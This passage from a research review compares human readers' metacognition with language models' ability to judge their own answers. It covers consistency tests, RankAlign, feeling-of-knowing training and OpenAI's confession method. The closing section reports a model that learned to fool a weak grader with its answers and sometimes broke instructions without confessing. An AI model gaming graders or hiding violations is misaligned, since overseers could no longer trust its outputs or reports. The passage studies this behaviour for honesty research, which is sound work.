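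$$\operatorname{logit}\, \mathbb{E}[Y] = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 C_{\text{adj}},$$

where $A$ is the model's accuracy on medical exam questions about the concept. More accurate models repeated fewer mistakes, as one would expect. But more consistent models repeated more of them. The estimate of $\beta_2$ was 1.116 (p = .036), which means that a model scoring .2 higher on consistency had about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the consistency dilemma, because consistency is useful when models check their own work, yet it came with more mistakes.

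The finding is fragile and holds only between models. After the researchers allowed for overall differences between models, consistency no longer predicted which concepts a model would get wrong (p = .66). The comparison in effect includes only nine models, because the researchers had lost access to Gemini 3 Pro by then. It also depends heavily on the test of incomplete reasons, without which the estimate falls to 0.617 and is no longer statistically significant (p = .236).

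Mancoridis and Hitzig suggest that this test matters because many of the medical mistakes were also omissions. A model counts as consistent on this test if it admits that its explanation is incomplete. But the more consistent models tended to leave out more safety warnings, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

Stronger models may look inconsistent because they are bad at writing incomplete explanations on purpose. GPT-5 correctly diagnosed a girl's knee problem, and its deliberately incomplete explanation cited her age, her sports injury and where her knee was tender. It left out the imaging result but included enough that a reader might well accept the diagnosis. When GPT-5 later denied that the explanation was incomplete, it may have judged correctly, having failed to write an incomplete one in the first place. If capable models often include too much in this way, they will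 look inconsistent even while making fewer medical mistakes.

A tendency to say yes could have a similar effect. In 10 of the 12 tests, the consistent reply is yes, even when the question is whether an example is invalid. A model that said yes to everything would get a perfect score on all 10, and it might also be quick to accept a patient's own theory about chest pain. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not separated consistency from this tendency. Asking half of the questions in reverse would be a simple way to separate them.

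### Training a model to agree with itself

Researchers can also train models to be more consistent, which tests more directly whether consistency brings understanding. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studied small models such as Gemma 2 2B. When this model completes the sentence "Olives are a kind of", its most likely next word is "fruit", but when asked whether olives are fruit, it answers no. The researchers compared how likely the model was to produce each of many candidate answers with how strongly it endorsed them, then trained it to rank the answers in the same order on both measures.

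On questions about categories, the training raised the correlation between the two from .76 to .94, but the model became slightly worse at telling true statements from false ones (its AUROC fell from .970 to .935). On a task about replacing a word with a synonym, the correlation rose from .58 to .77, but the words the model was likely to produce became a much poorer guide to which synonyms were acceptable, with accuracy falling from 78% to 51%.

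Perfect agreement isn't even the right goal. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, point out that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are equally correct names for a blocked blood supply to the heart, so a model should endorse both. But it should usually produce the first, because people say it more often. They therefore adjust the score of an answer $y$ to a question $x$:

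$$s(y \mid x) = \log p_{\text{right}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{wrong}}(y \mid x).$$

The first term reflects how likely the model is to give $y$ when asked for a right answer, and the second how likely it is to give $y$ when asked for a wrong one. A common phrase tends to be likely in both cases, so subtracting the second term removes some of the advantage a phrase gets from being common. Training with corrections of this kind raised the correlation by up to 27 points over the best earlier method. It also made the models better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, without making them worse at judging answers. The training used some labeled answers, so the gain didn't come from agreement alone.

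### Rejecting an answer and knowing where it came from

When GPT-4o identifies a failed rhyme in its own poem, its reply depends on the text of the poem and not on how it chose the word. Any reader could find the same fault, and GPT-4o could find it in someone else's poem.

The same applies to the test that uses right answers with wrong reasons, although it sounds like a test of surface matching. The researchers told the model to write the bad explanation. That explanation played no part in producing the answer, or at least nobody checked whether it did. A model that spots the bad explanation can assess an argument, but it might still be unable to tell whether it worked out the answer or remembered it.

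Many answers produced by surface matching are correct. "Friday is the name of his horse" correctly solves the original riddle, so a model that judges it in a fresh conversation should accept it, even if it recited the answer from memory. Generator-evaluator agreement would therefore be high for these answers, even though a test of surface matching needs to flag them.

Neither study of self-judgment had a second model judge the same outputs, so neither can show whether a model judges its own outputs better than another model would.

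Consistency checks could still be useful as a baseline for self-report. Researchers could use matched variants of each question to label a model's right answers as surface matching or understanding. They could then measure how well disagreement across rewordings, or between the model's definition of a concept and its use of that concept, predicts the labels. Asking the model whether it used surface matching would be worthwhile only if its judgment improved on that prediction.

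## Making the judgments more accurate, in readers and in models

Psychologists have found several ways to help readers judge their own understanding, mostly by steering them toward better cues. Some of these have rough counterparts for language models. Researchers can also train a model to judge itself by rewarding accurate predictions or honest admissions.

### Keywords and summaries after a delay

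In *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts*, Thiede, Anderson and Therriault (2003) had students list five keywords that captured the essence of each text. One group listed them right after reading each text, another after reading all the texts, and a third listed none. The students who waited were the best at judging which texts they had understood. They also used further study time more effectively and learned more as a result.

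Thiede and Anderson (2003), in *Summarizing can improve metacomprehension accuracy*, made the same comparison with summaries. Students who wrote their summaries after a delay judged their understanding more accurately than those who wrote them immediately or not at all.

The delay matters because the situation model outlasts memory for a text's wording and individual ideas. A student who can still summarize a text after several minutes and several other texts is probably relying on the situation model, which students also use to answer inference questions.

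Students had to produce something from memory, not just wait, for their judgments to improve. In 2005, Thiede and colleagues found no benefit when students only made their judgments later, thought about the texts, or read keywords instead of writing them.

Readers may not notice why delaying a summary helps. Griffin and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment in which students wrote summaries either immediately or after a delay. In both conditions, students said they based their judgments on how much they could recall, but recall predicted their test scores better after a delay. In terms of the earlier formula for cues, $r_{JT} = r_{JC} \times r_{CT}$, the delay seems to have raised $r_{CT}$, the link between the cue and the test, while readers kept using the same cue.

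### Explanations and concept maps

Self-explanation works during reading, so it needs no delay. Griffin, Wiley and Thiede introduced it to this field in 2008. They told students who were rereading a text to explain the meaning and relevance of each sentence or paragraph to themselves, and suggested questions such as "How does it relate to previous paragraphs?" These students judged their understanding more accurately than students who only reread the text. The benefit did not depend on their working memory or reading skill.

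When Griffin and colleagues used the same instructions again in 2019, students who explained the texts to themselves judged their understanding more accurately than a control group, by 0.75 standard deviations. But in 2014 Jaeger and Wiley had found no benefit with similar students and texts. Their self-explaining students were, if anything, less likely to report using cues from the situation model. Reading and explaining at the same time may have left them too little attention for monitoring their understanding.

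A concept map is a diagram of the ideas in a text and the connections between them. Readers who draw one can judge their understanding by how many sensible connections they managed to make. In a 2012 experiment with seventh graders, Redford and colleagues found that drawing maps improved students' judgments while studying finished maps did not, so the benefit came from trying to make something, as it did with keywords.

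### Expecting questions that require inferences

Readers can also judge their understanding more accurately without any extra task if they know what kind of understanding the test will measure. In 2011, Thiede, Wiley and Griffin told some graduate students in education to expect questions about specific details and others to expect questions about connections between parts of the text, and gave each group matching practice questions. All the students then took both kinds of test. Their ratings better predicted their scores on the kind they had expected.

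Detail questions and inference questions can look much alike. For a text about volcanoes, one detail question is how many of them lie around the Pacific Ocean, which a single sentence states. One inference question is where a volcano is least likely to occur. The text says only that most volcanoes are at the edges of continents, along island chains or beneath the sea, so the reader has to work out that the middle of a continent is the best answer.

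The 2011 experiment had no control group, and its participants had studied how reading tests work. The later experiments by Griffin and colleagues used undergraduates, added a group that was given no expectation about the test, and separated the description of the test from the practice questions. A one-sentence description was enough to change which scores the ratings predicted. Practice questions without the description made no difference, perhaps because students mistook the inference questions for difficult memory questions.

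In their last experiment, with 160 students, expecting an inference test improved accuracy by 0.79 standard deviations, about as much as self-explanation. Students who did both were more accurate than those who did only one, by about 0.52 standard deviations. This suggests that the two methods work differently. Self-explanation gives readers better cues, and expecting an inference test helps them choose among the cues they have.

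A 2016 study by Wiley and colleagues tested the combination in a college course on research methods, using the assigned readings. Students who received both sets of instructions judged their understanding more accurately, chose better study strategies and got higher quiz scores. The design can't show how much each part contributed, but the results show that the methods can work outside the laboratory.

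### How much the methods help readers

A 2020 meta-analysis combined 28 comparisons between readers who used one of these methods and readers who did not, with 2,236 participants. It counted only tests that required readers to make inferences or apply the text. The average correlation between judgments and scores was .14 without a method and .41 with one. By the earlier conversion, readers would put about 57 in 100 pairs of texts in the right order without a method and about 70 with one.

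The pooled effect was 0.46 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.60. Some small studies without significant results seem to have gone unpublished, but correcting for them lowered the estimate only to 0.41.

| Method | Effect on the accuracy of judgments | Effect on comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting inference questions | Large | Small to medium, borderline |
| Completing a diagram after a delay | Medium to large | No reliable effect |
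| Writing a summary after a delay | Medium | No reliable effect |
| Drawing a concept map | Medium, borderline | Medium to large |
| Listing keywords after a delay | Small to medium | No reliable effect |
| Reading the text twice | Small to medium | No reliable effect |
| Self-explanation | No reliable effect (two studies) | No reliable effect |

The ranking of the methods is uncertain because the differences between them were not statistically significant overall. Summaries and keywords are the clearest evidence that monitoring is separate from understanding, because they made readers better at judging what they had understood without helping them understand more.

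Failures to replicate are fairly common. Writing keywords after a delay did not help some groups of schoolchildren, and across all tasks done after a delay, school students benefited about half as much as university students (0.31 against 0.62 standard deviations). Children may write keywords that name minor facts instead of main ideas, which would give them a poor cue. Several studies found no benefit from rereading. Delayed summaries made no difference in an experiment that used only two texts and measured accuracy within each text instead of across a set.

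### Counterparts for a model

These methods suggest asking a model to explain its answer before judging it, hiding the original text while it judges, or telling it that altered questions will follow. The studies described here test versions of the first idea and parts of the second, but none tests the third.

| What readers do | What a model could do |
|---|---|
| Explain the text to themselves | State which details the answer depends on, then judge |
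| Write keywords after a delay | Write notes, then judge in a fresh conversation that contains only the notes |
| Expect inference questions | Answer, learn that versions with a changed detail will follow, then predict its score on them |

All three have a problem that hardly arises with readers. The label on a model's answer concerns how the model reached that answer, but a model that works out the question while explaining may end up judging its second attempt instead. If explaining a text improves a reader's understanding, that doesn't matter, because the reader's rating predicts a later test, which will measure the improved understanding.

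Researchers could deal with this by giving the matched variants twice, first in fresh conversations to see how the model handles the question without help, and then at the end of the conversation that contains the explanation to see what it can do after explaining. A model's judgment might predict only one of the two sets of results.

Explaining also gives a weaker cue to understanding for a famous question than for an ordinary text. A student who hasn't understood a passage about monetary policy will struggle to explain it. A model that has memorized the riddle of the cowboy and his horse has probably memorized explanations of it too, so it may explain the solution fluently whether or not it would notice a change in the story. It would be harder for the model to recite an answer if it were asked which details could change without affecting the solution.

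The delay is the hardest method to copy with a model, because the question stays in the conversation word for word. Removing the question and leaving only the model's own notes would come closest. As a control, researchers could give the model notes written by another model, which should help less if writing the notes is what matters. But removing the question wouldn't remove what the model memorized in training, and it might recall a well-known riddle from a single keyword.

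There is some evidence that text in the conversation distorts a model's judgment. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to indicate whether it could answer a question, then put short passages in front of 1,460 questions. They removed any passage that contained the right answer.

| Text before the question | Average judged chance of being right | Actual accuracy |
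|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 41% |
| Unrelated words | 18% | 42% |
| Related words | 67% | 48% |
| Related sentences, correct | 68% | 51% |
| Related sentences, incorrect | 77% | 40% |

Incorrect sentences on the right topic made the model most confident, although its accuracy fell by about a point. Unrelated words made it far less confident but did not lower its accuracy. The model behaved much like a reader who judges a text by how familiar the topic feels. Fu and colleagues did not run the same test on an untrained copy, so it is unclear whether the training caused this sensitivity.

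The third method would be the easiest to try, since one sentence was enough to help readers. Following Griffin and colleagues, researchers could tell a model to expect either rewordings of the question or versions with a detail changed, ask it to predict its score, and then give it both tests. If its predictions fit whichever test it was told to expect, it must have had some information relevant to each. Researchers should describe the test only after the model has answered, because doing so earlier could make it read the question more carefully. Readers benefited even when they learned about the test after reading.

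The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a prompt telling models they are good at metacognition brought their stated uncertainty closer to their internal uncertainty. This made their statements more faithful, but it doesn't show that their internal uncertainty became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

### Whether reasoning first helps

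Most current models can write out their reasoning before they judge themselves. This is the closest thing to self-explanation that researchers have tested widely. The results conflict, partly because the studies measure different things.

Fu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write solutions to competition mathematics problems. They then showed the model longer and longer portions of each solution and asked, "Can you solve this problem correctly?" As the model saw more of the solution, its replies moved toward a definite yes or no.

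This shows that the model's certainty increased, but not necessarily its accuracy. The AUROC in this experiment measured how well the early replies predicted the model's own final reply, so a model with steadily increasing certainty in wrong answers would score just as well.

A smaller experiment in the same study did measure accuracy, using a copy of the model trained to judge itself and 440 problems.

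| How much of its solution the model saw | AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones |
|---|---|
| None, only the question | .60 |
| 25% | .66 |
| 50% | .67 |
| 75% | .74 |
| All | .91 |

Here the judgments did improve. The largest improvement came at the end, probably because the complete solution includes the answer, which the model could check as it would check anyone else's.

Other studies found that more reasoning can do harm. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models how confident experts are in claims about climate and health. Reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time, and letting them reason longer made them more overconfident. Letting a model search for evidence raised accuracy to 89.3%. The models were judging experts' confidence rather than their own, so this is only indirect evidence of how well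 a model can judge itself. It does suggest that reasoning might fail because it can produce more arguments for a guess without supplying the fact the model lacks.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions in one subject area that models got wrong however long they reasoned, and found that longer reasoning made them more confident in their answers. Calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for a Claude model between the lowest and highest reasoning settings. People also tend to become more confident when they have more time to think, even if their answers stay the same.

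A set that contains only wrong answers can't show whether relative accuracy fell, because the models' confidence in right answers might have risen as much or more.

The survey by Liu and colleagues reports two findings that bear more directly on relative accuracy. Sha and colleagues found that long reasoning traces can improve models' answers while making the models worse at assessing them. Barkan and colleagues found that leading models could predict their own success better than chance, but reasoning models were no better at it than others.

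Some of the conflict may come from when the judgment is made. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning from confidence after it. It trains the first on the model's success rate over a group of attempts, and the second on whether the single answer was right. On one set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had a calibration error 52.5% lower than with the best method that trained a single rating.

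Reasoning seems to help most when the reasoning steps contain evidence about the answer, as in mathematics, and least when the answer depends on facts the model lacks. Neither case shows whether reasoning helps a model detect surface matching, because the model may be newly solving a problem it first answered from memory.

### Teaching facts and teaching judgment

If a model learns new facts, does it also learn that it knows them? Fu and colleagues tested this in seven models. Psychologists use "feeling of knowing" for a person's sense that they know an answer before they have produced it. The researchers use the term for a model's reply to "Can you answer this question correctly?", without implying that the model feels anything. The score is

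$$J = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})},$$

where the two probabilities are those the model gives to each reply.

They first fine-tuned each model on factual questions and answers, which raised its accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points. They then trained it further to predict which questions it would get right. The table gives the AUROC of its judgments at each stage.

| Model | Original | After learning facts | After judgment training as well |
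|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | .519 | .503 | .730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | .529 | .494 | .777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | .739 | .519 | .790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .724 | .682 | .824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | .762 | .766 | .830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | .819 | .793 | .839 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .672 | .634 | .735 |

Learning facts made the judgments worse in six of the seven models. Only Qwen2.5-3B got much worse, and some of the smaller drops may be due to chance. Judgment training more than made up for the loss in every case. Models that received judgment training without learning new facts improved by similar amounts, so much of the gain did not come from reversing the loss.

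Judgment training doesn't always work. In a separate test, two older models, Llama 2 7B and 13B, learned to answer more questions, but their judgments of whether they were right stayed at exactly .500 after training.

The damage to Qwen2.5-7B varied considerably between training runs. In one run, ordinary training on 5,000 questions raised its accuracy on those questions from 68% to 87% but lowered its accuracy on new ones from 67% to 55%. The AUROC of its judgments on new questions fell from .688 to .519, and it classified almost everything as known. Three repeats of the training with slightly different settings gave an average AUROC of .627, a much smaller drop.

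Fu and colleagues also designed a gentler way to teach facts. The model answers in its own words, and the researchers correct only the mistake. If it writes that Charlotte Brontë wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, they replace the name with Jane Austen and train the model on those two words alone. This kept its accuracy on new questions at 68%, but its judgments about what it knew still got worse, with an AUROC of .603, no better than in the repeated runs of ordinary training.

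The researchers then trained the judgment on several versions of the model, saved at different points while it was learning the facts. Later versions might be able to answer questions that earlier ones couldn't, so the model couldn't succeed by memorizing a fixed list of questions it knew. This training raised the AUROC to .770, and a final round of reinforcement learning raised it to .809. An existing method scored .810 on the original model, before it had learned any new facts. The new method keeps judgments up to date as the model learns, but doesn't make them better than they were before.

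Keeping these judgments accurate takes repeated training. When the model learned three batches of facts in turn, the AUROC of a judgment trained after the first batch fell from .798 to .754 by the third. The model's rate of claiming to know answers it then got wrong rose from 46% to 75%. Retraining the judgment after each batch kept the AUROC near .80. Training a model to recognize its own surface matching would probably also need to be repeated whenever the model changes.

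In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained a model another way. They made many copies of it with small random changes, asked each copy factual questions, and separately asked whether it knew the answers. A copy earned one point for a right answer and one for judging itself correctly. They then moved the model toward the highest-scoring copies. If only the judgment had earned points, a copy could have scored well by answering every question wrongly and always saying it didn't know.

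In all five models, the training raised $d'$, which measures how well a model's yes and no replies separate right answers from wrong ones. It ranged from .04 to .64 before training and from .89 to 1.02 afterward. Three commercial models without this training, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored between .68 and .95.

Park and colleagues also tested whether the improvement would carry over to knowledge no model could have had before. They taught a small model facts about invented events, which raised its accuracy on questions about them from 1% to 52%, but its $d'$ barely changed, from .23 to .20. After they trained its judgment on ordinary trivia, its $d'$ on the invented events rose to .65.

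The published figures cast doubt on the rise, which would otherwise suggest that a model can learn a general skill of judging its own knowledge. After training, the model's judgments matched its actual results on only 49.0% of the questions, while 51.1% of its answers were right. Those numbers are consistent with a $d'$ of .65 only if the model said "yes" to about one question in a thousand. Either the result depends on a handful of "yes" replies or one of the figures is wrong.

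Even if the result is sound, it may not carry over to detecting surface matching. The model had trained on half of the questions about the invented events, and its accuracy of about 50% suggests that the test covered both halves. It could then have made accurate judgments by recognizing the questions it had seen, which wouldn't help distinguish matching from understanding when the questions are equally familiar.

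Training on correctness can also make a model rely more on how consistent its answers are. Fu and colleagues found that among questions their trained model always got wrong, it was more confident when it kept giving the same wrong answer. To teach a model to recognize surface matching, researchers would have to reward it for agreeing with labels from matched variants instead of correctness labels.

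### Training models to confess

A model may not disclose how it reached an answer even when it can tell. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove one reason for withholding this information. After answering, the model is prompted to write a confession, a separate report on whether the answer followed its instructions. The report lists what the answer was supposed to achieve, assesses whether it did, and notes anything the model was unsure about.

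During training, a second model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. This score determines the confession's reward and is kept separate from the reward for the main answer, so admitting to cheating doesn't lower the main answer's reward. Without this separation, training would tend to reward a model for hiding a shortcut that the grader had missed.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences, but the first has 11 words and the second has 19. In its confession, it reported that it had tried to follow the pattern and failed.

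OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, not just those with violations, so the confession rate depends on how often the model broke its instructions. The rate would be 91% if the model did so in half of all cases and 56% if it did so in a tenth.

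In a second experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. During training, the model learned to fool the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more honest, until it admitted nearly all its violations. The researchers suggest that telling the truth and citing evidence is usually easier than inventing a story that will satisfy a grader. The experiments were small, and OpenAI describes them as a proof of concept.

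Confessions remained accurate when the model had answered without any written reasoning. But a model can often find a violation by rereading its answer, as anyone else could, so this accuracy doesn't mean the confessions drew on its hidden states. The published results don't show privileged access, because they include no comparison with a second model reading the same answers.

The trained model usually failed to confess because the instructions were ambiguous or because it had not detected its own mistake. Surface matching may often go undetected too. A model that recites the right solution to a riddle has broken no instruction, and nothing in its answer looks wrong. It may have no reason to suspect a problem, like the readers who assumed they had understood a text until something interrupted them.

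The grader would also have trouble, because an answer from memory may use the same words as one from understanding. The grader can check a confession about word counts against the answer, but a neat explanation of why the cowboy's horse is called Friday would look honest either way. Researchers could instead score the confession against the model's results on matched variants of the question. This would reward the model for admitting that it answered correctly but would have failed if the question had been changed.
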